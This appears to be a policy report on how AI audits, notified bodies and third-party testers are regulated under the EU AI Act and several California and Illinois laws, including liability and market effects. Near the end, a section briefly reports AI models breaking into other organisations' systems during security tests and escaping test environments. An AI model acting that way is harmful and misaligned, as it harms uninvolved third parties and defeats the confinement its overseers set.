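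Other changes reduce the number of products the assessment covers. AI that serves only convenience, efficiency or ordinary quality control no longer counts as a safety component, unless its failure would endanger health or safety. Machinery has moved to a separate part of the AI Act, so the Act's assessment procedure no longer applies to it directly. The Commission must instead add equivalent requirements to the machinery rules, to apply by 2 August 2028.

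### Automated decisions at work in California

California's newest rules on automated decisions rely on notice and human review. SB 947, which became law on 30 September 2026, covers employers that use automated decision systems to manage staff. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 947* (2026) describes these systems as typically predictive AI that produces scores, classifications or recommendations to assist or replace human judgement.

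From 1 July 2027, an employer may not rely solely on such a system to discipline or dismiss someone. If the employer relies primarily on one, a person must corroborate the decision and the employer must notify the employee, according to the law firm Wiley's client alert, *California Closes Legislative Session with Significant AI and Privacy Developments* (2026). The employee can also ask for a description of the personal data the system mainly used.

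The official digest in CalMatters' *SB 947* (2026) mentions no duty to audit or test the system. An employer could send every notice on time and have a manager review every dismissal without learning whether the software is accurate. The review offers some protection, but a manager who doesn't know how often the software is wrong has little basis for overruling it.

The legislature weakened the bill before passing it. Earlier versions would have given workers a copy of the data from the past 12 months and let them sue for damages. The final law gives them only a description of the data and leaves enforcement to the Labor Commissioner and public prosecutors, with a civil penalty of $500 per violation. Governor Newsom had vetoed a predecessor, SB 7, in October 2025 because he found its rules overly broad, according to Bloomberg Government's *California Governor Vetoes Bill on AI Use in Worker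 Discipline* (2025).

### Companion chatbots: one bill shelved, one enacted

On 1 July 2026, the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813* (2026) noted that several bills had proposed independent AI audits but that California had not yet required them. Two bills on children's use of companion chatbots, AB 2023 and SB 1119, were then before the legislature, and both included an audit. AB 2023 didn't pass, and Senator Steve Padilla had it moved to the inactive file on 30 August, according to CalMatters' *AB 2023* (2026). Padilla's own bill, SB 1119, became law on 10 September. AB 2023's author, Buffy Wicks, was also one of SB 1119's three authors, according to Office of Senator Steve Padilla's *A Victory for Children*, so the sponsors had evidently settled on a single bill.

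The enacted audit requirement is less demanding than the one in AB 2023. The June version of that bill, which the California Senate Judiciary Committee analysed, would have required an annual audit under rules written by the Attorney General. The bill's opponents included the state's society of certified public accountants, whose members might have expected to sell some of the audits.

| | AB 2023, June 2026 version (not enacted) | SB 1119 (enacted) |
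|---|---|---|
| Frequency | Every year | First audit by 1 January 2029, then every two years, and before certain riskier changes |
| Choice of auditor | An independent auditor certified by the Attorney General | An independent auditor hired by the operator |
| Full report | Goes to the Attorney General | Stays with the operator unless the Attorney General has cause to request it |
| Public information | Annual report by the Attorney General, with a summary of each audit | High-level summary on the operator's website |

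SB 1119's main safety duties start on 1 July 2027. Before an operator releases a new or substantially modified chatbot, it must assess the risks to children and take reasonable measures against those risks. The assessment must summarise the results of any evaluations and explain how the operator carried them out. An operator that used only public benchmarks must justify not running other tests. SB 1119 sets stricter requirements for the quality of testing than many AI laws do, but the operator can do all the testing itself.

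The auditor checks whether the operator has adopted policies to meet the law and followed them. The auditor's report must document the operator's tests of whether its safeguards work, but the law doesn't require the auditor to repeat those tests or run any of its own. If an operator tested its suicide safeguards only with short conversations, the auditor could record that without finding out how the chatbot behaves two hours into a conversation.

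An operator must get an extra audit before a substantial modification if its risk assessment shows an increased risk to children. The operator writes that assessment, so it largely controls whether it needs the extra audit. A careful assessment can lead to an auditor's bill and a delayed release, which the operator may avoid by doing a superficial one. Prosecutors can act against an operator that breaks the rules on risk assessments, but they would first have to find out that the assessment was poor.

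Operators with less than $500 million in revenue in the previous year are exempt from the audit until 2032. Operators that don't allow children to use their chatbots can also avoid the audit, but they must still comply with the rules on checking age. The revenue exemption spares start-ups the expense, but it may leave some popular companion apps without an audit for years.

The operator must send the Attorney General a summary of each audit within 30 business days. A company officer must confirm that the summary is accurate, though not under penalty of perjury. If the Attorney General requests the full report, the operator may redact trade secrets and private information but must explain what it withheld. Earlier drafts of SB 1119 would have had the auditor send the report directly to the Attorney General, according to CalMatters' digests of the bill's successive versions.

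The text of SB 1119 on GovBuddy contains two alternative audit sections. The longer one sets rules on the auditor's independence, competence and fees, and requires the lead auditor to sign under penalty of perjury. It applies only if AB 1405, the law creating a register of AI auditors, does not take effect by 1 January 2027. Governor Newsom has signed AB 1405, so the shorter section, which has none of those provisions, should apply. The perjury requirement described in the bill's digest will probably never take effect, unless AB 1405 imposes an equivalent. The legislature seems to have intended SB 1119 to govern only the operators and to leave the auditors to AB 1405.

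Penalties under SB 1119 could be large because a prosecutor can seek them for each affected child. The maximum amounts are the same as in AB 2023. At $5,000 per child, a negligent failure that affected 10,000 children could cost up to $50 million, far more than the $3 million maximum for a single violation in Illinois. How many children a missing audit "affects" is less clear, and a court may have to decide. Children and parents can sue over actual harm from failures in specified protections, such as the crisis protocol, but not over a missing audit.

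### Working from the supplier's evidence

A company that uses someone else's AI often can't inspect it. The French retailer sees the applications that go in and the scores that come out, but not the training data, the model's internal workings or the vendor's failed tests. Under the AI Act, the vendor writes its technical documentation for authorities and notified bodies. The retailer is entitled to instructions for use, which must describe the system's purpose, accuracy, known risks and the oversight it needs.

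The vendor may depend on a supplier too, for example if its software runs on another company's language model. The Act requires those two companies to agree in writing what information and technical access the vendor needs to comply. The retailer has no equivalent right against the model company. If the model company overstates how well its model handles French CVs, the vendor can repeat the error in its documentation and then in the instructions it gives the retailer, who may have no way to detect it.

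The retailer can still measure results by counting how many men and women the software recommends, and by comparing the scores of the people it hired with how well they performed. An external tester hired by the retailer has the same limited access unless the vendor agrees to provide more. The best time to ask for test reports, a trial version or a right to audit is before signing the purchase contract, while the vendor still wants the sale.

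Testing for ethnic bias is harder, because EU law treats ethnicity as specially protected data. The Omnibus lets deployers of high-risk systems process such data to detect bias, where this is strictly necessary and no other data would work. One condition is that no other party may receive or access the data. Read literally, this condition prevents a retailer that relies on the new permission from giving applicants' ethnicity to an outside auditor. The auditor might instead write a program, have the retailer run it on its own computers, and receive only the totals. That would protect applicants' privacy, but the auditor would have to trust the retailer to run the program on the right data.

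California's new laws create a similar dependence. To comply with SB 947, an employer may need its supplier's help to describe the data behind a dismissal. Under SB 1119, the operator of a companion app must have its risk assessment and audit done even if it rents the underlying model from another company. The act entitles the auditor to the documentation reasonably necessary for the audit but does not separately require the model's supplier to provide it, so the operator has to secure the supplier's help by contract.

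### When a user becomes the provider

A deployer can acquire the provider's duties, including conformity assessment, through its own actions. Under Article 25 of the AI Act, this happens in three situations:

- **Rebranding:** it puts its own name or trademark on a high-risk system that is already on the market, although a contract can allocate the duties differently.
- **Substantial modification:** it changes a high-risk system in a way that the original assessment did not foresee, and the change affects compliance or the system's intended purpose.
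- **New purpose:** it takes a system that was not high-risk and gives it a high-risk use.

Suppose the retailer retrains the screening software on its own past hiring decisions. If the vendor planned for this and covered it in its conformity assessment, the retailer probably remains a deployer. If the vendor didn't foresee it, and the retraining affects accuracy or bias enough to put compliance in doubt, the retailer becomes the provider. The retailer then needs a new conformity assessment, which it can carry out itself for hiring software.

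The last situation may surprise companies. A retailer that sets up a general-purpose chatbot to rank job applicants has given it a high-risk purpose, and may have become a provider without writing any code. The retailer would then have to document and assess a system it knows very little about.

Under the Omnibus, the original provider must give these new providers enough technical documentation to assess compliance, tell them about known limitations and ways the system fails, and grant them targeted access for testing. These duties, and the duty to make written agreements with suppliers, now carry the same maximum fines as a provider's other duties.

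The original provider can avoid the duty to cooperate by clearly stating that customers must not turn its system into a high-risk one. A chatbot company can do this with a sentence in its terms of use. A retailer that ignores the restriction would still have all the provider's duties, but would have no right under this article to the evidence it needs to fulfil them.

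## Duties on auditors and evaluators

Most of the laws described so far penalise the tester's customer, but not the tester, for a missing or inadequate test. California and the EU also regulate some testers. From 2029, only registered auditors may check whether companies' AI controls meet California law, and the state is setting up a voluntary designation for organisations that assess AI risks. EU countries can fine notified bodies, the organisations designated to check products against EU law, or withdraw their designation. Other testers answer mainly to private accreditors and to general contract and negligence law.

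### California's register of AI auditors

Governor Newsom signed AB 1405 and SB 813 on 9 September 2026. Both laws regulate auditors, and neither requires any company to buy an audit, although StateScoop's *Newsom signs legislation establishing framework for third party AI auditors* (2026) refers to "new audit requirements".

As enacted, *AB 1405* (CalMatters, 2026) applies to "covered" audits, which assess the internal controls, processes or systems that a company needs in order to comply with state law. An audit of a companion chatbot under SB 1119 is covered. A test of whether a model can help someone build a weapon probably isn't, because it measures the model rather than the company's controls, so an evaluator such as METR could run one without registering. "State law" seems to mean California law, since registered auditors must list the California laws under which they audit. If so,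 a firm could do the Illinois audit for a San Francisco developer without registering.

The state's Government Operations Agency must open the register on its website by 1 January 2029. From that date, nobody may offer, sell or conduct a covered audit without registering. A firm must submit its contact details, any accreditations, a description of its services (500 words at most), and a standard operating procedure that names the standards it applies. It may redact trade secrets from the procedure. The agency publishes this information with a registration number, which the firm must display in its advertising. The agency also charges an annual fee that covers the cost of running the scheme.

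Unlike a typical licence, registration under the act requires no examination or minimum experience. The act also doesn't require the agency to check a firm's methods before listing it, so customers who consult the register will mostly learn what each firm claims about itself. The agency must publish a notice that registration is not an endorsement.

A registered audit firm must not take on an audit if it has a financial, business or employment relationship that would reasonably be expected to impair its independence. It can't audit a system or control that it materially designed, built or operated for the customer. It also can't assign anyone who worked for the customer within the past 12 months in a role with material responsibility for the subject of the audit. The audit team must collectively have the necessary skills, and the firm must keep the evidence behind its results for ten years.

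Two of these protections could be stronger. An individual auditor may not seek or accept a job with the customer while taking part in an audit, but may do so as soon as the audit ends. Earlier versions of the bill imposed a 12-month wait. The act also does not expressly ban contingent fees. It allows "reasonable compensation", and a fee that rises with a favourable result would probably count as an interest that impairs independence, but an express ban like the one in Illinois would have removed the doubt.

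The auditor's report must give the audit's scope, results and supporting documentation, suggest remedies for any deficiencies where appropriate, and describe whether the customer followed its own safety standards. It must also describe the audit's limitations, including anything in scope that the auditor didn't assess and any material gaps in the evidence or access. For example, if a chatbot company refuses to hand over its test logs, the auditor must record how the refusal affected the audit. The report goes to the customer, and AB 1405 gives the public no right to see it. If someone accuses the auditor of breaking the act, the agency can obtain the information it reasonably needs to investigate, which could include the report.

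The auditor signs and dates a statement that the audit complied with the act, but not under penalty of perjury, so nothing replaces the perjury provision in SB 1119's unused alternative section. According to the California Senate Judiciary Committee, a July 2025 draft of AB 1405 would have prohibited auditors from knowingly making a material misrepresentation in a report. The enacted version does not expressly ban this, but an auditor who lied would breach the duty to exercise objective judgement.

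AB 1405's independence rules may also fail to cover the first audits, because they bind only registered auditors. Chatbot operators must have their first audits done by 1 January 2029, the day the ban on unregistered auditors begins. Unless the agency opens the register early, unregistered firms will carry out all of these audits. SB 1119 still requires an "independent" auditor but says little about what that means, because its longer section is not in effect.

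A saving clause could widen the gap. It provides that AB 1405 shall not "otherwise affect the conduct of" any audit required by a statute that becomes operative before AB 1405's effective dates. Read literally, this might exempt chatbot audits permanently and leave the register with very little to cover. The legislature more likely wanted to avoid delaying audits while the agency builds the register, but the agency or a court may have to decide which reading applies.

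### How California can discipline an auditor

Anyone, including an auditor's own staff, can report a registered auditor for misconduct through the agency's website. An audit firm may not punish an employee for reporting it, or use an employment contract to prevent a report, if the employee has reasonable cause to believe that the firm is breaking the act. This protection could matter a great deal because a junior auditor who was told to copy last year's findings knows about the misconduct, while a customer that received an easy audit has no reason to complain.

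The agency may then investigate, but doesn't have to. It can remove the firm from the register for any violation and refer it to the Attorney General or another enforcement authority. Before removing the firm, the agency must give it written notice of the reasons and a reasonable opportunity to fix the problem or contest the decision. The act sets no waiting period before a removed firm can apply again.

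AB 1405 contains no fines of its own, but a prosecutor could probably use California's general unfair competition law, which covers unlawful business practices and allows civil penalties of up to $2,500 per violation. That law would also be the obvious way to penalize a firm that never registered, because AB 1405's main sanction is removal from the register. Removal would close a small company that sells only California AI audits, while a large consultancy would lose one line of work and might suffer more from the harm to its reputation.

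Licensed accountants and accounting firms must register like everyone else, but the act treats them as meeting its rules on independence and reports if they comply with their profession's standards, including those of the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants. Their reports must still cover the subjects the act requires. If the agency finds that an accountant in good standing has broken the act, it notifies the California Board of Accountancy, which investigates and reports back.

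This arrangement has considerable advantages. Accountants already work under detailed independence rules, and they may risk more than a specialist AI firm does by signing a careless AI audit, because the board can suspend or revoke the licence their careers depend on. But the board's expertise is in financial audits, so it may find it hard to judge whether an auditor should have noticed that a chatbot company's tests of its suicide safeguards were too short.

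### Designation under SB 813

SB 813 creates a more demanding, voluntary status for AI auditors. An independent verification organization (IVO) is an AI auditor that the Government Operations Agency has designated as expert in assessing AI risks and in identifying the metrics and methods for doing so. Companies, universities and non-profits can apply. The agency has until 1 January 2028 to publish its application requirements and criteria, so California has no IVOs yet.

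The law leaves most of the detail to the agency, but the criteria must at least take account of whether an applicant:

- assesses risks and identifies the metrics and methods behind its assessment;
- has staff or contractors with enough technical expertise;
- manages its conflicts of interest, and accepts no payment that depends on the results;
- is independent of the company it assesses, with no operational or management dependence on it.

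An applicant must also disclose the benchmarks, technologies and methods it proposes to use, so the agency has something to examine before it grants the designation. AB 1405, by contrast, lets a firm join the register by filing its documents. The value of the agency's review will depend largely on whether its staff can tell a good benchmark from a bad one. The agency must also convene working groups that include AI safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies, so some of the companies that IVOs will assess will help shape the criteria.

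SB 813 requires the agency to write procedures for suspending or ending a firm's designation as an independent verification organization (IVO). The procedures must account for failure to follow appropriate standards, material misrepresentations in audit reports, conflicts of interest, poor record-keeping, cybersecurity lapses, and conduct that casts reasonable doubt on the IVO's integrity or competence. The bill sets no fines, and a firm that loses its designation may continue assessing AI systems as long as it doesn't call itself an IVO and registers for any work that AB 1405 covers.

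An IVO reports to the agency and the legislature once a year, beginning no sooner than 12 months after its designation. The report summarises the IVO's standards and methods and describes relevant changes in its governance, funding or application details. It doesn't have to include what the IVO found at any company. Legislators will therefore learn how IVOs say they work, but will need other evidence to judge the quality of that work.

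SB 813 expressly does not require anyone to hire an IVO or undergo a covered audit as a condition of developing, deploying or operating AI in California. Its author, Sen. Jerry McNerney, describes it as a "voluntary flexible framework" in his office's *Newsom Signs McNerney’s Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*. Under an earlier version, according to the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee, a state agency would have published an "advanced safety standard" for systems that substantially exceeded the minimum requirements. A company could have hired an IVO in the hope of meeting that standard. The enacted law offers companies no equivalent recognition.

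Illinois requires large developers of frontier AI to buy an audit every year but sets no penalty for an auditor that does it badly. California's AB 1405 and SB 813 regulate auditors but don't require anyone to hire one, and California's only statewide audit mandate for AI products covers companion chatbots. The two states' laws may partly complement each other. A developer covered by the Illinois law could hire a Californian IVO to show that its auditor has "demonstrated competence", and the IVO might lose its designation if it misrepresented something in the Illinois report, since SB 813's grounds for suspension aren't limited to work under California law. But neither state requires the developer to choose an IVO.

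### Notified bodies in the EU

For the few high-risk systems that need outside assessment, the EU's AI Act both obliges the provider to obtain it and regulates the notified body that carries it out. EU law separately sets independence rules for the auditors of very large online platforms.

A testing or certification company becomes a notified body by applying to its country's notifying authority, a public office that may not itself sell assessments or advice. The company specifies which types of AI system it is competent to assess. If the authority is satisfied, it notifies the European Commission and the other member states, which can object. Only bodies that have completed this procedure may carry out conformity assessments as notified bodies under the Act, according to *Notification*, a guide from Germany's network regulator, the Bundesnetzagentur.

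Accreditation, a formal finding by an official accreditor that a testing body is competent, makes the application easier. Other countries then have two weeks to object, instead of the two months they get if the authority relied on other evidence. Jacobs, Kuch and two colleagues, who all work for Germany's accreditation body, describe the process in *Conformity assessment procedures under the AI Act* (2026). Each EU country has a single national accreditor, a non-profit public authority that assesses private testing bodies against international standards and then monitors them.

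The applicable standard depends on the assessment. For the AI Act's own procedure, the association of European accreditors recommends ISO/IEC 17065, the standard for bodies that certify products, because the procedure covers technical documentation as well as management. For AI in certain machines, boats and radio equipment, it recommends the standard for bodies that certify management systems, with added requirements on product knowledge. These recommendations aren't binding. Jacobs and colleagues show that many of the older product procedures differ fundamentally from the AI Act's, so a body may be well qualified to assess a product but have little experience with the AI inside it.

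The Act's independence rules are stricter than California's. Osborne Clarke's merged text shows that a notified body must be independent of the provider, the provider's competitors and any other operator with an economic interest in the system. It may not be directly involved in designing, developing, marketing or using high-risk AI systems, except for systems it needs for its own operations, and it may not provide consultancy that could conflict with its independence. In California, an auditor can advise a customer on one system and audit another if the relationship wouldn't reasonably be expected to impair its judgement. The relevant article of the Act doesn't mention contingent fees, but they would be hard to reconcile with its general duty of impartiality.

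A notified body needs permanent access to staff who understand the relevant AI systems and data, and enough in-house expertise to judge its subcontractors' work. It can subcontract only with the provider's agreement and remains fully responsible for the result. It must carry liability insurance unless the state takes on the liability. The Act also requires notified bodies to avoid unnecessary burdens on providers, especially small ones, while maintaining the required rigour. These duties could conflict when a start-up asks for a quick assessment.

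A notified body that refuses, suspends or withdraws an approval must also inform the other notified bodies, which makes it harder to shop around for a lenient assessor. If one body refuses the stadium vendor from the earlier example and the vendor applies to another, the second should already know. In New York, by contrast, a company whose hiring tool does badly with one bias auditor can try another without the second finding out.

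### Losing a designation, and fines under Article 99

A notifying authority must investigate without delay if it has good reason to think that a notified body no longer meets the requirements or is neglecting its duties. It restricts, suspends or withdraws the body's designation depending on how serious the failure is. The Commission can also investigate, and can withdraw a designation itself if the member state fails to act. This is useful where a national authority is reluctant to discipline a prominent local company.

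A notified body's failures also hurt its customers. The authority must have the body suspend or withdraw any certificates it should not have issued. If the body loses its designation, its other certificates stay valid for nine months, provided that the provider's national authority confirms that the systems pose no risk to health, safety or fundamental rights and another notified body takes responsibility for them in writing. The national authority can extend that period. Vendors therefore have at least one selfish reason to care whether their assessor is competent, since a careless one could leave them looking for a replacement at short notice, with their sales at stake.

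Under Article 99 of the Act, notified bodies face the same maximum fines as providers and deployers of high-risk systems. The maximum is €15 million or 3% of turnover, whichever is higher, or whichever is lower for smaller companies. It would be €90 million for a testing group with €3 billion in turnover and €150,000 for a specialist with €5 million. The fines cover breaches of the rules on independence, competence, operations and most aspects of subcontracting. They don't expressly cover the duty to inform other notified bodies of a refusal, so an authority would probably have to enforce that duty by threatening the body's designation.

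Article 99 also allows fines of up to €7.5 million or 1% of turnover for a provider that gives a notified body incorrect, incomplete or misleading information in reply to a request. AB 1405 has no similar penalty for a customer that misleads its auditor.

### How many notified bodies there are for AI

EU countries had probably designated no bodies, or almost none, under the AI Act by late 2026. The rules on designation have applied since 2 August 2025, but many countries were slow to set up the necessary authorities. Team-NB, an association of notified bodies for medical devices, said in its comments on the 2026 amendment that designation could begin only after further EU and national measures, perhaps in early 2027. It was writing about its own sector, so a body for biometric systems could have been designated sooner.

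DEKRA, a large German testing company, seems to be the nearest thing to a first AI notified body. In March 2026, it announced that it had become the first accredited certification body for biometric AI systems under the Act (DEKRA, 2026). Accreditation is an earlier stage that supports an application for designation but doesn't replace it.

The count understates Europe's capacity to assess AI, because many bodies already assess medical devices, machines and other products. Under the amended Act, bodies notified under the relevant product laws can assess the AI in such products if they meet the main requirements on independence and competence. They must apply for designation under the AI Act by 28 January 2028. Even so, Taylor (2025), in *Euro Roundup*, reported a warning from Team-NB in October 2025 that a shortage of bodies able to review AI devices could "massively hinder" the Act.

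No pool of assessors yet exists for biometric systems. From 2 December 2027, a vendor without complete standards to follow will need a notified body to assess a new system before putting it on the market. If only one or two notified bodies exist by then, vendors may have to queue, and the assessors will have little need to compete on price or rigour. Authorities can exempt particular systems for exceptional reasons such as public security, but only for a limited time.

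### Private accreditation of certifiers

Outside these schemes, no AI law described here stops any firm from auditing a company against ISO/IEC 42001, the standard for AI management systems, and issuing a certificate. Careful buyers use accreditation to identify serious certifiers.

In 2025, the international standards bodies published ISO/IEC 42006, which sets requirements for organisations that certify companies against ISO/IEC 42001. It builds on ISO/IEC 17021-1, the general standard for certifiers of management systems, and adds rules on matters such as auditors' knowledge of AI and the length of audits. A minimum length is sensible because certifiers compete on price, and the simplest way to cut the price of an audit is to spend fewer days on it. The general standard also requires a certifier that has provided internal audits of a management system to wait two years before certifying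 it.

An accreditor inspects the certifier's office and reads a sample of its files. It also watches the certifier's staff carry out a real audit, a practice known as witnessing. If it finds problems, it can demand corrections, narrow the range of certificates the accreditation covers, or suspend or withdraw the accreditation. It can't fine the certifier or compensate anyone who relied on a bad certificate.

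A certifier that loses its accreditation can usually keep selling unaccredited certificates. The sanction therefore works only if buyers look for the accreditor's mark, and a business customer whose questionnaire asks whether a supplier "has ISO 42001" may not. In the United States, several private accreditors compete for business from certifiers, who pay them. This gives accreditors the same conflict of interest that auditors have, although accreditors review one another under international agreements, which limits how lenient any of them can be.

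Accreditation tests a certifier's procedures more than the truth of its conclusions. An accreditor's assessor who watches an audit can see whether the auditor asks sensible questions, but is unlikely to discover that the audited company hid a failed safety test, because the accreditor depends on the same records as the auditor.

### When a tester is liable to outsiders

A customer can sue a tester for breach of contract if the tester does careless work. The people the test was meant to protect have no contract with the tester, and whether they can sue depends heavily on the country and the type of harm.

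Europe's leading example is a case about breast implants made by Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP), a French manufacturer that filled them with industrial silicone instead of the approved gel. TÜV Rheinland, a German notified body, had approved PIP's quality system and announced its inspections in advance. PIP was insolvent, so Elisabeth Schmitt, who had received its implants in Germany in 2008 and later had them removed, sued TÜV Rheinland for €40,000. She argued that checking PIP's invoices and delivery notes would have exposed the fraud.

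In *Schmitt v TÜV Rheinland* (2017), the EU Court of Justice held that a notified body had no general duty to make unannounced inspections, examine the devices or read the manufacturer's business records. But if evidence suggested that a device might not comply, the body had to take all the steps necessary to meet its obligations. The court also held that the rules on medical devices existed to protect patients, but did not automatically give them a right to damages from a notified body, which depended on national law.

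National courts then reached different results. Germany's Federal Court of Justice rejected Schmitt's claim in 2017 because TÜV Rheinland had no reason to suspect the fraud. In a 2020 case brought by a health insurer, it held that a notified body could in principle be liable to patients if it culpably breached its duties. In France, a court in Toulon found TÜV Rheinland liable in 2013, an appeal court cleared it in 2015, and the Court of Cassation set aside the appeal judgment in 2018. The Paris Court of Appeal found the company negligent in 2021, and the Court of Cassation confirmed its liability in 2023, 13 years after the fraud came to light.

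The same reasoning could well apply to AI, because the AI Act uses the same type of notified body and doesn't give injured people a specific right to sue one. A notified body that approved a face-recognition system based on its documents might owe nothing to a man the system later misidentified. It would be more likely to be liable if it had read reports of repeated misidentifications and done nothing. The EU has since required notified bodies for medical devices to make unannounced audits at least every five years. The AI Act requires periodic audits for systems assessed under its own procedure, but doesn't require them to be unannounced.

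Courts in common-law countries such as the United States and England have often protected auditors from liability for purely financial losses. In *Ultramares v Touche* (1931), New York's highest court refused to hold an accounting firm liable in negligence to a lender that had relied on its audit. Judge Benjamin Cardozo feared liability "in an indeterminate amount for an indeterminate time to an indeterminate class". New York later allowed such claims if the auditor knew that a particular party would rely on the report for a particular purpose and had dealings that linked it to that party. In *Bily v Arthur Young* (1992), California's Supreme Court limited ordinary negligence claims to the auditor's client, but people the auditor specifically meant to influence can sue over negligent misstatements. Auditors who commit fraud have much less protection.

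Under these rules, an investor who bought shares in an AI developer after reading its published Illinois audit probably couldn't recover losses from an auditor who was honest but careless. A bank would have a much better case if it and the developer had jointly commissioned the auditor's report before the bank lent the developer money.

Courts are more willing to hold certifiers liable when someone is physically injured. In *Hanberry v Hearst* (1969), a California appeal court allowed a woman who had slipped in new shoes to sue the magazine publisher that had endorsed them with its Good Housekeeping seal. In *Perrett v Collins* (1998), England's Court of Appeal held that an inspector who certified a light aircraft as fit to fly owed a duty of care to a passenger injured in a crash. By contrast, England's highest court refused in 1995 to hold a ship inspector liable for cargo lost at sea.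 A parent whose child came to harm after using an audited chatbot could cite the injury cases in a claim against the auditor, especially if the operator had advertised the audit.

The parent would still have to show that a careful audit would have prevented the harm. That is difficult when the auditor checks policies, has no power to withdraw the product, and delivers its report to a company that may ignore it. Testers also limit their liability by contract and state in their reports who may rely on the findings. These terms can't bind outsiders directly, but they make it harder for an outsider to argue that relying on the report was reasonable. Liability to outsiders therefore gives testers a fairly weak incentive to be careful in most situations, though it is a real risk in a few.

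### When a test causes the damage

A test can also harm people who never knew it was happening. In 2026, several AI companies disclosed that their models had entered other organisations' systems during security tests. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026) describes one group of cases in which the models' instructions described a simulation, but a configuration error had connected the models to the internet.

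None of the rules for testers described above deals directly with such accidents. SB 813 allows an IVO to be suspended for cybersecurity lapses, and the AI Act requires notified bodies to meet suitable cybersecurity requirements. Neither prescribes how to isolate a dangerous test. Many security evaluators will fall under neither scheme because they test models instead of auditing compliance.

General law has to cover what AI laws leave out. If an external tester runs a developer's model on a network the tester built, and the model breaks into a hospital's records, the hospital could sue both companies for negligence. A court would probably ask who controlled the network, who knew what the model could do, and who could have stopped it. The tester looks more at fault if it left a connection open, and the developer does if it knew the model tended to escape from test environments and failed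 to warn the tester.

California's AB 316, in force since January 2026, bars a defendant that developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing that the AI caused the harm autonomously. The word "used" should cover a tester. Defendants can still dispute whether their conduct caused the harm or whether they could have foreseen it, but the 2026 incidents will make foreseeability harder to deny.

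Criminal liability is less likely for an honest mistake. The main American computer-crime statute punishes intentional access without authorisation, and a tester who believed that the model was confined probably lacks that intent. A developer's permission is no defence for a deliberate attack on somebody else's systems, because a developer can authorise attacks only on systems it controls.

In November 2026 California sued OpenAI over its models' break-in at Hugging Face, alleging that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public by building AI without safeguards* (2026). The case concerns OpenAI's own testing, so it may not settle how to divide responsibility between a developer and an outside evaluator.

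The contract between the developer and the tester can settle who ultimately pays. It might require the developer to reimburse the tester for accidents caused by undisclosed behaviour of the model, and require the tester to pay for its own configuration errors. The hospital can still sue either of them, and will probably choose the richer one. A small non-profit evaluator might be unable to pay for a serious accident, and neither AB 1405 nor SB 813 requires testers to carry insurance. If evaluators have to bear the whole risk, some may stop testing models for hacking ability, one of the abilities that most need an outside check.

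### Duties and sanctions compared

The table lists the main duties and sanctions for testers alongside those for their customers. In SB 1119, the operator may be the company that developed the model or one that rents it.

| Law | Developer or provider | Deployer or operator | External tester |
|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois act (SB 315) | Large frontier developers: annual audit from 2028; up to $1 million, then up to $3 million per violation | No audit duty | Rules on competence, independence and the report; no penalty for the auditor in the civil penalty section |
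| New York City hiring law | No duty to arrange an audit | Employer: bias audit within the past year; up to $500, then $500 to $1,500 per violation | Must be independent for the audit to count; no penalty |
| California SB 1119 | No separate audit duty unless it operates the chatbot | Operator: audit every two years, the first by 2029, with exemptions; up to $5,000 per affected child for negligence, $15,000 if intentional | Must be independent; no penalty for the auditor in the section expected to apply |
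| California AB 1405 | None | None | Registration from 2029, independence, competence, required report; removal from the register and referral to the Attorney General |
| California SB 813 | None; hiring an IVO is optional | None; hiring an IVO is optional | IVOs only: designation criteria and annual reports; suspension or loss of designation |
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Conformity assessment and most other duties; up to €15 million or 3% of turnover | Correct use, oversight and monitoring; same maximum fine | Notified bodies only: independence, competence, insurance; same maximum fine, and loss of designation |
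| Private accreditation under ISO/IEC 42006 | None | None | Accredited certifiers only: competence, impartiality, audit time; suspension or loss of accreditation |

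## How recurring duties become recurring purchases of testing

A register of auditors creates no work for them by itself. They earn money when companies order tests, and companies order more of them when a law gives them little choice. A simple product gives the number of outside tests that a law produces in a year:

tests per year = duty-holders × systems per duty-holder × tests per system per year × share of tests done by outsiders

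Multiplying the result by the average price gives yearly spending, so spending is zero if any factor is zero. The EU's AI Act will cover many hiring and credit-scoring systems, but it lets providers assess these themselves, so it will create hardly any direct work for outside assessors in those fields.

Thresholds, exemptions and definitions determine the number of duty-holders. The number of systems depends on whether the law requires a test of the company or of each system. Illinois requires an audit of the company's compliance, so a developer with five frontier models buys one audit, whereas New York City requires an audit of each hiring tool. The frequency depends on a date in the law or an event such as a new release. The share of tests done by outsiders is 1 if the law requires an outside tester, and otherwise depends on how many companies prefer one.

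Suppose that eight large frontier developers each need one Illinois audit a year, and that each audit costs $1 million. The whole market would be worth $8 million a year.

Suppose a thousand employers each use one hiring tool that needs a yearly audit. The formula gives 1,000 audits a year. But if all the tools come from the same twenty suppliers, and one audit per supplier can serve every client, twenty audits a year are enough. At an assumed $20,000 per audit, sharing cuts yearly spending from $20 million to $400,000, a much smaller market than the one supported by the law with eight duty-holders.

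New York's rules allow employers to share some audits. An employer may rely on an audit based on other employers' data if it has given the auditor its own data or has never used the tool. Sharing avoids a lot of repeated work, but it also means that twenty suppliers buy the audits instead of a thousand employers, and each supplier is buying an audit of a tool it sells.

### What triggers the next test

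A fixed schedule is the easiest trigger to enforce, because anyone who knows the date of the last audit can work out when the next is due. But the schedule can be a poor match for the pace of model releases. If an auditor finishes in January and the developer releases a much more capable model in March, the next audit may be most of a year away.

A law can instead tie the test to a new or substantially modified model. The Illinois General Assembly did this for transparency reports but not for audits, so a developer that releases four models in a year publishes four reports and buys one audit. The developer's framework must describe how the developer decides that a modification is substantial enough to need a new report. The developer therefore helps define when a report is due, and it could try to split a large change into several small ones. Under the EU's code of practice, each of the four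 releases could lead to an outside evaluation, unless an exemption applies.

Certificates also need to be renewed. Under the AI Act, a notified body's certificate lasts at most four years for an Annex III system, such as one for biometric identification, and at most five for AI in products covered by other safety laws. The provider can have it extended after a reassessment.

A certificate for an AI management system lasts three years, and the certifier makes shorter surveillance visits in between. As a rule of thumb, each year's surveillance takes about a third as long as the first audit, and renewal takes about two-thirds. If the first audit takes 12 days, the certifier can expect to sell another 4 days of work in each of the next two years and 8 in the fourth year, when the certificate comes up for renewal. The surveillance visits also give the certifier a chance to notice if a company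 stopped following its procedures soon after it got the certificate.

| Trigger | Example | Pattern of sales | How the customer can affect the timing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed calendar | Illinois audit, every year from 2028 | Regular | Very little |
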